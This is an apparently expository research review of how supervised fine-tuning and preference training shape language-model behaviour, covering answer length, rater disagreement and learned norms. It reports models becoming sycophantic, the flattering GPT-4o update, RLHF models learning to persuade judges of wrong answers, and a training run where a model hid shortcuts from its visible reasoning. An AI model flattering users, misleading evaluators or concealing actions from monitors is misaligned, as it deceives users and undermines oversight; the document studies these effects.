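Lambert's *Beyond “Just Style”* reproduces the answers that two versions of Tülu 3 70B gave to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" The SFT version's answer is four paragraphs of plain prose, about 290 words. The DPO version's answer is about 550 words, most of them in three lists whose 13 items all start with a bold label. Some of the extra length is filler, such as a line about recommendation systems. But the DPO answer also explains that a model can infer a reward function from people's choices between pairs, which is the method's central idea. The SFT answer only mentions "preferences between actions" in a list of feedback types.

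The answer grew even though the developers had used a form of DPO that corrects for length. Lambert attributes this to training fitting the average rater, who likes longer, more complete answers. One answer from each version can't show how typical the change is, but the tendency is common enough that AlpacaEval, a popular automatic test, now corrects for it. A judge model compares each answer with a reference answer from GPT-4 Turbo, and a statistical adjustment estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long.

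On this corrected measure, the Tülu 3 developers reported a rise from 26.3% to 49.6% between the SFT and DPO versions of the 70B model. Its TruthfulQA score rose from 55.7 to 67.9, while its score on PopQA, a test of obscure facts, fell from 48.6 to 46.3. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give scores for the same stages of their Instruct models:

| Test | 7B: SFT | 7B: DPO | 7B: final | 32B: SFT | 32B: DPO | 32B: final |
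|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate (AlpacaEval) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| Obscure facts (PopQA) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO raised the win rate by more than 20 points at both sizes even after the correction for length, so length can't be the whole explanation. Ettinger and colleagues report only the corrected figure, so the size of the raw gain is unknown. The older *SimPO* (2024), by Meng, Xia and Chen, reports both figures for Llama 3 8B trained with SFT and then DPO. DPO raised the raw win rate from 4.6% to 15.5% and the corrected one from 6.2% to 18.2%, so the correction didn't shrink the gain. The correction raised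 both models' scores because the reference answers are long. It doesn't remove the effect of headings, lists or a friendlier tone, all of which a judge may reward.

The OLMo 3 developers also worked on the cause of the extra length. In a fifth of their unfiltered pairs, the preferred answer was more than about 540 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat and multi-turn prompts, they kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens, which made the trained model's answers much shorter. Scores on mathematics fell, but the team's own testers almost always preferred the model with shorter answers.

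### More than better imitation

The large gains in mathematics followed training on pairs of answers that no person had compared. For about half of the OLMo 3 Instruct pairs, the developers took the preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a tiny model of the same family, Qwen3 0.6B. For most of the others, they used GPT-4.1 to choose between answers. The DPO stage therefore trained the model to answer more like a strong model and less like a weak one.

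This setup let Ettinger and colleagues test further SFT on the preferred answers alone, which most studies of preference training leave out. They used a development version of their 7B reasoning model, which averaged 70.3 over ten benchmarks after the original SFT. Further SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers paired with the tiny model's raised it to 72.9. They suggest that the preferred answers were worse than the demonstrations the model had already learned from, so copying them made the model worse, but the contrast with even worse answers was still informative.

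That is strong evidence that rejected answers can add something. They added almost nothing in the code-completion experiment by Erfanian and colleagues, but the SFT model there had only just begun to learn from good answers, whereas OLMo 3 had already seen a great many. DPO also raised the share of competition problems that the model solved at least once in up to 32 tries. Ettinger and colleagues describe this as expanding what the model can reason about, but the SFT model might have solved the same problems in a few thousand tries.

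### Agreement with the user

Researchers disagree most sharply about sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 7B a thousand multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then objected to each answer in 11 ways. The SFT version switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time and the DPO version 32%.

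Three months later, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, concluded that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three open model families, including the small SmolLM3, for three kinds of sycophancy. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers before and after preference training. On the opinion test, a score of 50% would be neutral.

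| Behaviour | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer under pressure | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Siding with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Validating or sparing the user when giving advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Yang and colleagues stress that sycophancy rose in only four of the nine cases, but three of those four are OLMo 3, which became more sycophantic on every test. Blank and colleagues likewise found a rise in OLMo 3 and a slight fall in Tülu 3, so the two studies agree on the direction in which each model's tendency to give up correct answers changed. They differ mainly in the size of the change. Yang and colleagues used a harsher test, with up to four escalating rebuttals that ended in citations, and the SFT version of OLMo 3 already gave way on most of it.

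Blank and colleagues also found why the two families differ. Qwen3 32B, the source of many of OLMo 3's preferred answers, gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, the source of the rejected ones. When the researchers trained a model only on pairs of answers from these two sources, it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that Qwen3 0.6B's answers became the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of source models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two source models' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Training Tülu 3's SFT version on answers from the same two Qwen models also more than doubled its sycophancy.

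The preference pairs contained no visible sycophancy. About 4% were multi-turn conversations, and a user corrected a fact in only 11 examples, none of which showed the model wrongly backing down. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples barely reduced the sycophancy. SFT on the preferred answers produced less than half the increase in sycophancy that DPO did, while six other methods that use both preferred and rejected answers produced at least as much as DPO.

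Among the behaviours in the staged releases, this is the strongest candidate for one that the training data didn't demonstrate. The preference data didn't show it, and it grew much more when training included the rejected answers than when it left them out. The SFT version already gave in 12% of the time, so the behaviour wasn't wholly new. It also didn't come from raters who enjoy agreement, because the large model's answers were automatically labelled as preferred.

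The result also weakens Yang and colleagues' argument that SFT exposed the models to more sycophancy than preference training did. They measured how strongly each training set activated an internal direction linked to sycophancy. SFT and preference examples scored about the same on average, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. But DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so a small, consistent difference can matter more than the average content of either. In all three model families, the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones.

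### Two kinds of giving way

Part of the disagreement comes from treating different behaviours as one. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured how far a user's suggestion moves a model and how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. Let $\hat a$ be the model's own answer, $x$ the answer that the user suggests, $p_0$ the model's probabilities without the suggestion and $p_s$ its probabilities with it. Then

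$$\text{gap}_0 = \log\frac{p_0(\hat a)}{p_0(x)}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \log\frac{p_s(\hat a)}{p_s(x)}$$

The model can switch to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a base model gives its answer 60% and the suggested one 20%, for a gap of 1.1, while a fine-tuned model gives them 95% and 1%, for a gap of 4.6. The same push of 2 changes the base model's answer but not the fine-tuned model's. In the real models, post-training made the favoured answer's lead two to twenty times larger. A fine-tuned model may therefore change its answer less often even if the user influences it just as much.

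Every base model already gave way to a suggestion placed before the question, and did so more when it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Fine-tuning mostly preserved this ranking of sources. When told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models largely kept their answers, but every fine-tuned version abandoned them more often. This increase began at SFT, and DPO then made backing down less common in Tülu 3 and more common in OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3. These tests measure only a single answer letter, so they may not predict how a model behaves when it can reason first.

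The average rate at which a model yields to pressure can also stay level while the cases in which it yields change. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 models by asking each to judge short moral stories and then disagreeing with its answer. Most models often changed their answers under this pressure before any post-training, but which stories they did this on was largely determined later. After adjusting for answers that changed without any pressure, the SFT version of OLMo 3 7B Instruct accounted for 53% of the remaining pattern in the final model, and the DPO version for 92%. In the Think version, SFT accounted for 89%. As with the loss of variety in these two models, the stage responsible for most of the change depends on the model.

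### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

Unlike those preference stages, OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, used ratings from ordinary users. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses so readily that OpenAI started to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

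If that account is right, one reward used in preference training had kept flattery down, while another encouraged it. The new version did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small-scale trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway.

The episode is useful as a natural experiment because the same product changed within days. It does not isolate the effect of user ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and added newer data, and OpenAI published no measurements that separate these causes. OpenAI's explanation is plausible and comes from the people best placed to know, but they were explaining their own company's mistake.

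### Which words and values change

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) measured what fine-tuning changes at the level of single tokens. It took answers written by fine-tuned models and checked how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the base model ranked the chat model's token first 78% of the time and in its top three 92% of the time. The tokens that shifted were mostly stylistic, such as greetings, transitions and safety disclaimers, and were more common near the start of an answer.

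The finding suggests that fine-tuning changes little, but some of that result comes from the method. The base model is given the fine-tuned model's earlier words at every step. Once an answer has begun with an apology, even a base model will probably continue with a refusal, so one shifted token can determine the next hundred. Rankings also miss changes in confidence, which Yao, Parihar and colleagues later found to be large. The Llama 2 comparison covers SFT and RLHF together, so it doesn't show which of them shifted the tokens.

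Studies of values have measured the effects of SFT and preference training separately. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) asked models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. SFT changed the answers quickly, and the changes depended on the data. After training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, Llama 3 3B gave neutral answers about immigration 38 percentage points more often. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset, instead left the share of neutral answers almost unchanged and raised the share of supporting answers by 15 points.

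Bhatia and colleagues conclude that ordinary preference data has little effect after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but some of the shifts they report are not negligible. On climate change, PPO raised supportive answers by 20 points, and SimPO, a variant of DPO, raised them by 27. Both shifts are smaller than the largest ones from SFT.

They attribute the generally weak effect to the data, since the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions. To test this, they wrote pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points, while PPO left it unchanged, apparently because its KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point. Preference training can thus change a model's values substantially if the paired answers differ in values and the method allows it. In the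 sycophancy results, however, pairs that looked neutral still changed the model, so reading the data is not a reliable way to rule out such an effect.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, studied a narrower conflict, between honesty and kindness. They asked models what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and fitted the choices to a model that psychologists had developed for polite speech. It treats the value of a remark as a weighted sum:

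$$U = \omega_{\mathrm{inf}}\,U_{\mathrm{inf}} + \omega_{\mathrm{soc}}\,U_{\mathrm{soc}} + \omega_{\mathrm{pre}}\,U_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The three terms stand for conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a certain balance between the two. Murthy and colleagues estimated the weights on these terms throughout preference training for eight combinations of starting model, dataset and method. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training. Training on a dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness led to more weight on the listener's feelings than training on a synthetic dataset did. The starting model mattered more than either the dataset or the choice between DPO and PPO.

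The starting models for that last result were the Instruct versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, which their developers had already post-trained. The lasting difference between them could come from pretraining, but also from earlier SFT or earlier preference training.

### Factual accuracy in reasoning models

Released reasoning models offer another comparison of training stages, but it has little bearing on human preferences because the models' reinforcement learning relied mainly on automatically checked rewards. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested these models on two sets of factual questions in May 2025. The table gives one example of each training route and shows accuracy before and after it.

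| Route | Example | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| SFT only | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |

All four models with both stages improved on both tests, while those with only one stage mostly got worse and had poorer calibration. The groups differ in much besides the number of stages, so these results don't establish that the two stages correct each other's faults. DeepSeek-R1 is far larger than the other models in the table, and its "before" score comes from DeepSeek-V3, a finished assistant rather than the model R1's training started from. The Qwen3 32B comparison is between the same model with reasoning switched on and off, so it tests the benefit of reasoning rather than training. Accuracy also doesn't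 distinguish admissions of ignorance from invented answers.

### Blaming the wrong stage

A clearly observed behaviour can still be attributed to the wrong training method. In 2022, users noticed that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave much the same answer to some questions each time they sampled it. Researchers discussed this as an effect of RLHF for months before OpenAI disclosed that the model had received no RLHF. It had been trained by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model-written answers that labellers had scored 7 out of 7. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with PPO.

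The correction showed that a model could lose variety without reinforcement learning, but choosing only top-rated answers for training still applies human preferences. Those answers also came from a mix of previously trained models. If any of those models had been through RLHF, supervised training could have copied their lack of variety. In Kirk and colleagues' later experiments, PPO sharply reduced variety among answers to the same prompt, which makes this explanation plausible but doesn't show that it happened here.

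Much supervised fine-tuning can now pass on the effects of another model's preference training in the same way. The OLMo 3 developers replaced older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in their SFT data with new ones from GPT-4.1. Bhatia and colleagues trace WildChat's neutral tone to GPT-3.5, which generated the chatbot's replies. OpenAI had trained these models on human preferences, so a model fine-tuned on their answers can pick up habits from that training. In a comparison of the fine-tuned model's own checkpoints, those habits will appear to come from SFT.

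Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect their conclusion about sycophancy. As a first check, they scored a public set of human preferences and found that it activated their sycophancy direction less than either the SFT or the preference data did. This is weak reassurance, because the effect depends on what the teacher models had learned, and the companies that trained them have not published the data.

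Some older studies have an advantage because their supervised data did not come from preference-trained models. Contractors wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations, and Reddit users wrote the summaries in the early summarisation experiments. A current version of that design would fine-tune two copies of one base model on the same prompts, one on answers written by people and the other on answers from a preference-trained assistant. Any difference between the copies in flattery, hedging or layout would show how much the assistant's answers affect these traits during SFT, before any training on comparisons.

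## What aggregate ratings can show about learned norms

Models that follow quite different rules can have the same win rate or mean score. People often describe the results of preference training as rules, such as being truthful or putting safety before helpfulness, but most of the evidence for these descriptions consists of such averages.

A learned norm is a rule that a model's behaviour follows across cases, even when following it leads to less approval. The term doesn't imply that the model understands or endorses the rule. Behaviour that matches the rule on the cases people rated may not follow it elsewhere. For example, a model that hedges whenever a question looks difficult will often seem truthful, because hedged answers are rarely flatly false. But it will also hedge on difficult-looking questions that it could answer correctly, and it may confidently state a falsehood when a question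 looks easy.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose answer A beats answer B in 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The raters might all be undecided, each choosing A 60% of the time, or 60% of them might always choose A and the rest always B. The fitted gap is the same either way. At $\beta = 0.5$, the exact optimum then multiplies the odds of A over B by 2.25. This is a small improvement for everyone if they are all undecided, but if the population is divided, 40% of people now more often get the answer they reject.

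Two people chosen at random agree 52% of the time in both cases, so agreement between raters can't distinguish the two cases. Telling them apart requires the same person to rate several similar pairs, because only an undecided rater will keep switching.

An average over prompts can also hide poor performance on a small share of them. Suppose 5% of prompts are safety-critical, and a new model wins 60% of comparisons on ordinary prompts but only 20% on the safety-critical ones. Its overall win rate is 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 20% = 58%. A model that won 61% of the ordinary comparisons and lost every safety-critical one would also score about 58%. With 1,000 comparisons, the overall figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the two-point drop caused by the safety-critical prompts could easily be mistaken for chance variation. Scoring the 50 safety-critical comparisons separately would show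 the problem clearly.

Rules can also overlap. Suppose "be truthful" and "sound careful" favour the same answer in 90 of 100 pairs. Only the other ten pairs can show which rule a model has learned. Collecting more data of the same kind will help if raters' mistakes are random. It won't help if raters tend to mistake a careful tone for truth, because they will then favour the careful answer in most pairs where the rules disagree.

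### Rater agreement in the InstructGPT study

The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, according to Ouyang and colleagues. This is normal for such work, and OpenAI's researchers had agreed about as often when they rated summaries in 2020. Several situations would produce roughly this figure. All the raters could share a rule but each misapply it on about one pair in six. One rater in six could hold the opposite view from the rest on every pair. Or the raters could agree completely on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the others. Distinguishing these cases requires several people to rate the same pair, and most of OpenAI's comparisons had only one rater because of cost.

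A reward model's accuracy doesn't show which rule it has learned either. Suppose raters try to choose the truthful answer but make a mistake about one time in six. A reward model that had learned "be truthful" would match their choices about 84% of the time. One that had learned "sound careful", which agrees with truth on 90% of pairs, would match them 77% of the time. InstructGPT's reward models matched their own training raters 72.4% of the time. That is about 12 points below the 84% expected from "be truthful", while the two rules differ by only 7 points, so the reward models could have learned either rule.

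InstructGPT's excessive hedging may have come from the instruction to reward humility. If so, the model learned a related rule instead of the one raters meant to teach, but InstructGPT's win rate can't show whether this happened. Ouyang and colleagues also doubt that models should always be trained to match the average rater's preferences. For text that mainly affects a minority group, for example, developers may want to give that group's preferences more weight.

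### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns when raters differ. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was, which instructions they followed, or a passing lapse of attention. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. Up to a rescaling, an answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the alternatives:

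$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{b\neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers, and $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of all ratings that favour $a$ over $b$.

Suppose a user shares a business plan with a serious flaw, and raters rank three responses: a blunt correction, a gentle correction and simple praise. 60% of raters rank them in that order, while the other 40% put the gentle correction first, praise second and the blunt correction last. If first place scores 1, second 0.5 and last 0, the blunt correction averages 0.6, the gentle correction 0.7 and praise 0.2. The gentle correction therefore earns the highest reward, even though 60% of raters prefer the blunt one. The blunt correction would have won if praise had not been among the candidates. A reward model's ranking of two answers can thus depend on which other answers raters saw, so it is risky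 to interpret that ranking as a rule that any rater follows.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly a rater prefers one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that asks students whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose seeing this information is worth −1 to the 80% of students who are well off and +10 to the other 20%. Its average value is +1.2, but it loses 80% of comparisons and ends up with a reward 1.39 lower than that of leaving it out. They prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, however many it has. The ranking can be recovered in some cases, such as when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer.

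One test of these ideas used Anthropic's public preference data, in which raters judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The test prompts were jailbreaks, which are designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it matched raters' judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

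| Reward model | Harmful answer preferred | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness ratings only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, range of scores, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Raters judging harmlessness applied a fairly clear standard, but a reward model trained on their data merged with the helpfulness ratings scored the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time. Distributional preference learning, the remedy in the last two rows, fits a range of possible scores to each answer. The answers themselves explained 63% of the variation in scores for helpfulness data and 53% for harmlessness data, but only 41% for the mixture. The method therefore detected the merging without information about which instructions each rater had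 followed. Judging answers by the low end of their range halved the jailbreak rate.

A wide range is a useful warning, but its cause is uncertain. Raters may disagree, follow different instructions or make mistakes, all of which Siththaranjan and colleagues count as hidden context. A single set of anonymous comparisons can look the same in each case.

### Errors that raters miss

Adding more raters doesn't correct a mistake they all share. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers give overall scores to summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, while another group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect.

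They then told the models to write either cautiously or assertively and hid this instruction from the raters. They themselves also checked a sample of the answers. The table gives the share of answers marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

| Style requested | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

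Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, while the researchers found the most in them. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per style, so their ordering of the styles could be due to chance, but the gap between the two groups on assertive answers is far too large to be explained by chance. Overall scores also rose with how assertive an answer seemed (a correlation of 0.68), though this doesn't show that the tone caused the higher scores.

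OpenAI's contractors may have rewarded hedging, while these crowdworkers seem to have trusted confidence. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI had told its contractors to favour humility. If they are, raters in both studies used tone as a substitute for truth, and their instructions influenced which tone they favoured.

Asking raters directly about accuracy doesn't fully solve the problem. When Hosking and colleagues showed an answer beside the wrong prompt, raters marked it as less factual, although its facts hadn't changed. Their bad overall impression of the answer apparently affected their accuracy ratings, which should have been independent of it.

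In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) looked for similar substitutions in a reward model. They had GPT-4 label 19 features of the answers in Anthropic's preference data, then estimated how much each feature added to the reward. Training on this data raised the effect of harmlessness from −0.85 to +2.09 points and reduced the effect of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The reward model had moved towards what the data was meant to teach, though eloquence still raised the reward. These estimates are correlations, so "harmless" could stand for anything that usually accompanies harmless answers in this dataset, such as an apologetic opening.

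After training on these pairs, the reward model still gave the higher score to the answer the human rater had rejected in 26% of them. Some of this mismatch is probably due to noise in the ratings rather than a failure to learn. GPT-4 labeled 73% of all pairs as having no clear difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. Among the other pairs, when the reward model favored the rejected answer both before and after training, GPT-4's choice matched the rater's only 34% of the time.

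The most direct evidence in *SEAL* comes from an experiment that changed the tone of answers. A separate language model rewrote about 1,600 pairs of answers in a different style while keeping their meaning, and the reward model's agreement with human raters fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of losing agreement rose by 12% if the rejected answer had become more positive, and by 13% if the preferred answer had become less positive. These effects are small, but a reward model that tracked only helpfulness and harmlessness should not have shown them.

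### More convincing but no more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report an apparently stark case of a model learning the wrong rule. They trained models with SFT and then PPO on two tasks: answering a two-choice question about a long passage and arguing for the answer, and writing a program. People then judged whether each output was correct, with three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program.

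| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it doesn't simply reflect failures on different questions. The judges spent slightly longer on the PPO model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort. In one case, they approved a PPO program that passed 27% of the full test suite and rejected a supervised one that passed 58%. The PPO program was harder to read, but it passed every test the judges wrote.

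However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code and found serious problems with the reading task. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the reward model never saw the passage, and that the language model saw a version cut so short that, in GPT-4o's judgment, 86% to 88% of questions had become unanswerable. The language model could therefore rarely determine the right answer and was never reliably rewarded for giving it, so persuasion was almost the only thing it could learn. The supervised model already chose option B 88.5% of the time.

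In their full account on ICLR Blogposts, Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, gave both models the whole passage and let the language model reason before answering. PPO now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the gain depended on access to the passage.

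They didn't repeat the human study, so the corrected model might still be more convincing when it is wrong. They also left the programming experiment largely untested, although they found that the training setup had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. That experiment rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues deliberately chose this narrow reward because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

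The original reading result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but comparing the two versions shows that preference training improved correctness when the reward model could check it and persuasion when it couldn't. Approval ratings alone would not have distinguished these outcomes.

### Policies that agree until conditions change

Even an accurate reward can fail to determine which rule a model learns. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built models whose competing rules they knew in advance. They fine-tuned a small Gemma model on two characters' responses to multiple-choice questions labelled A or B. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. After supervised fine-tuning, the model acted as each character about half the time and got 40% of questions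 right under either label.

Reinforcement learning on questions with label A raised accuracy on them to 63% but cut accuracy to zero on identical questions with label B. The original Gemma model had scored 65%, so training mostly recovered an existing ability by making the Alice role almost certain. Testing only questions with label A would have missed the drop.

A simple model explains why some rules win. Suppose a language model is a mixture of fixed policies with weights $w_i$, and policy $i$ earns an average reward $r_i$ during training. If gradient ascent adjusts only the weights, through the usual softmax formula, then

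$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_i}{w_j} = w_i(r_i-\bar r) - w_j(r_j-\bar r), \qquad \bar r = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

If two policies share the highest reward $r^*$, the right-hand side becomes $(w_i - w_j)(r^*-\bar r)$. This is positive when policy $i$ starts with more weight and some other policy has a lower reward. Training therefore increases the lead of the policy that was already more common.

A norm and a proxy that agree on every rated case earn the same reward. If real training resembles the model, the supervised stage could determine which one preference training strengthens. An experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues fits this prediction. Its demonstrations came from three policies, which answered questions dated up to 2024 (80% of demonstrations), 2025 (15%) or 2026 (5%) and refused later ones. After reinforcement learning on 2025 questions, the trained model followed the 2025 policy 81% of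 the time, although the 2026 policy would have earned the same reward. Further training on 2026 questions shifted it to the 2026 policy. Accuracy on questions dated 2027 stayed at zero throughout.

Barzdukas and colleagues planted these rules, used explicit labels, and rewarded correct answers rather than human approval. They present the results as proof that such failures can exist, and don't expect natural failures to look much like these.

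*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a less artificial parallel. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model could avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them, and anyone reading only the reasoning would have seen an improvement.

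### Held-out raters

One reply is that InstructGPT generalised beyond its raters, since the second group of contractors, who had not taken the screening test, also liked its outputs. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their training raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, only 2.8 points lower than for the raters used in training.

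This is good evidence that training did more than fit the personal tastes of about 40 people. It is much weaker evidence about which shared rule the model learned, because new raters can have the same weaknesses as the old ones. In Wen and colleagues' study, the people who accepted wrong programs had not supplied the training reward either. If most people take confidence as a sign of accuracy, a model that learns to sound confident will please new raters as reliably as the original ones.

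Testing with held-out raters can't rule out a divided population either. Two groups drawn from a population split 60 to 40 will each be split about 60 to 40, so both will give the model about the same win rate. The held-out contractors agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more often than the first group, but raters can agree because they share either an error or a standard. OpenAI tested the model with new raters and new customers' prompts, but did not choose prompts on which competing rules would give different answers.

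### Tests that could identify a norm

Researchers can write such cases deliberately. In a minimal pair, two answers differ in only one respect. To separate truth from caution, they can write four versions of an answer, true or false and plain or hedged, and have the reward model score each one. Here are some invented scores:

| | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| False | 0.6 | 1.4 |

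Truth adds 0.4 to the score and hedging adds 0.8. This reward model always scores the true answer higher when the tone is the same, so it would pass a test that varied only the facts. But it also scores a hedged falsehood 0.4 higher than a plain truth, which predicts that 60% of raters would choose the falsehood. The language model needs a separate test, since it may not have learned everything the reward model rewards. Researchers can compare the probabilities it gives to the four versions before and after preference training.

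Changing only one feature of an answer takes care. Hosking and colleagues' instructions about tone seem to have changed the number of errors as well as the style, so their assertive and cautious answers weren't minimal pairs. The rewrites in *SEAL* came closer to being minimal pairs, although they relied on one model to preserve the meaning and another to check that it was preserved.

A norm must also hold when following it lowers approval. For example, a user may hope to hear something false, or raters may prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. Researchers should first confirm that approval favours breaking the rule, then count how often the model follows the rule before and after preference training. The training objective makes this test hard to pass. If the false answer's reward is 0.5 higher and $\beta = 0.5$, the exact optimum divides the odds of the true answer by about 2.7.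 A supervised model that chose the true answer 80% of the time would then choose it about 60% of the time.

If a model stayed at 80% or improved, either it carried the rule over from other prompts or its training stopped well short of the optimum. Checking whether its answers to neutral prompts had shifted as much as expected from the rewards would help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy when it released its flattering update to GPT-4o, and cases like these would have been an obvious basis for one.

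To find out whether raters share a rule, researchers need to record who rated what. Several people should rate each pair, and each person should rate enough similar pairs for a pattern to appear. Ten pairs can be enough, because someone who chooses A-type answers 60% of the time, independently on each pair, will make the same choice ten times in a row only 0.6% of the time. Researchers can then report a reward gap for each group of raters, grouping them by knowledge and available time as well as by values. If a model gains approval from hurried raters but not from experts who check its claims, it has probably learned to make its answers look correct.

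The people who give overall scores should also be different from those who check for particular errors. Hosking and colleagues found that checking for errors first made raters' overall scores depend more on those errors, so the same people can't measure both independently.

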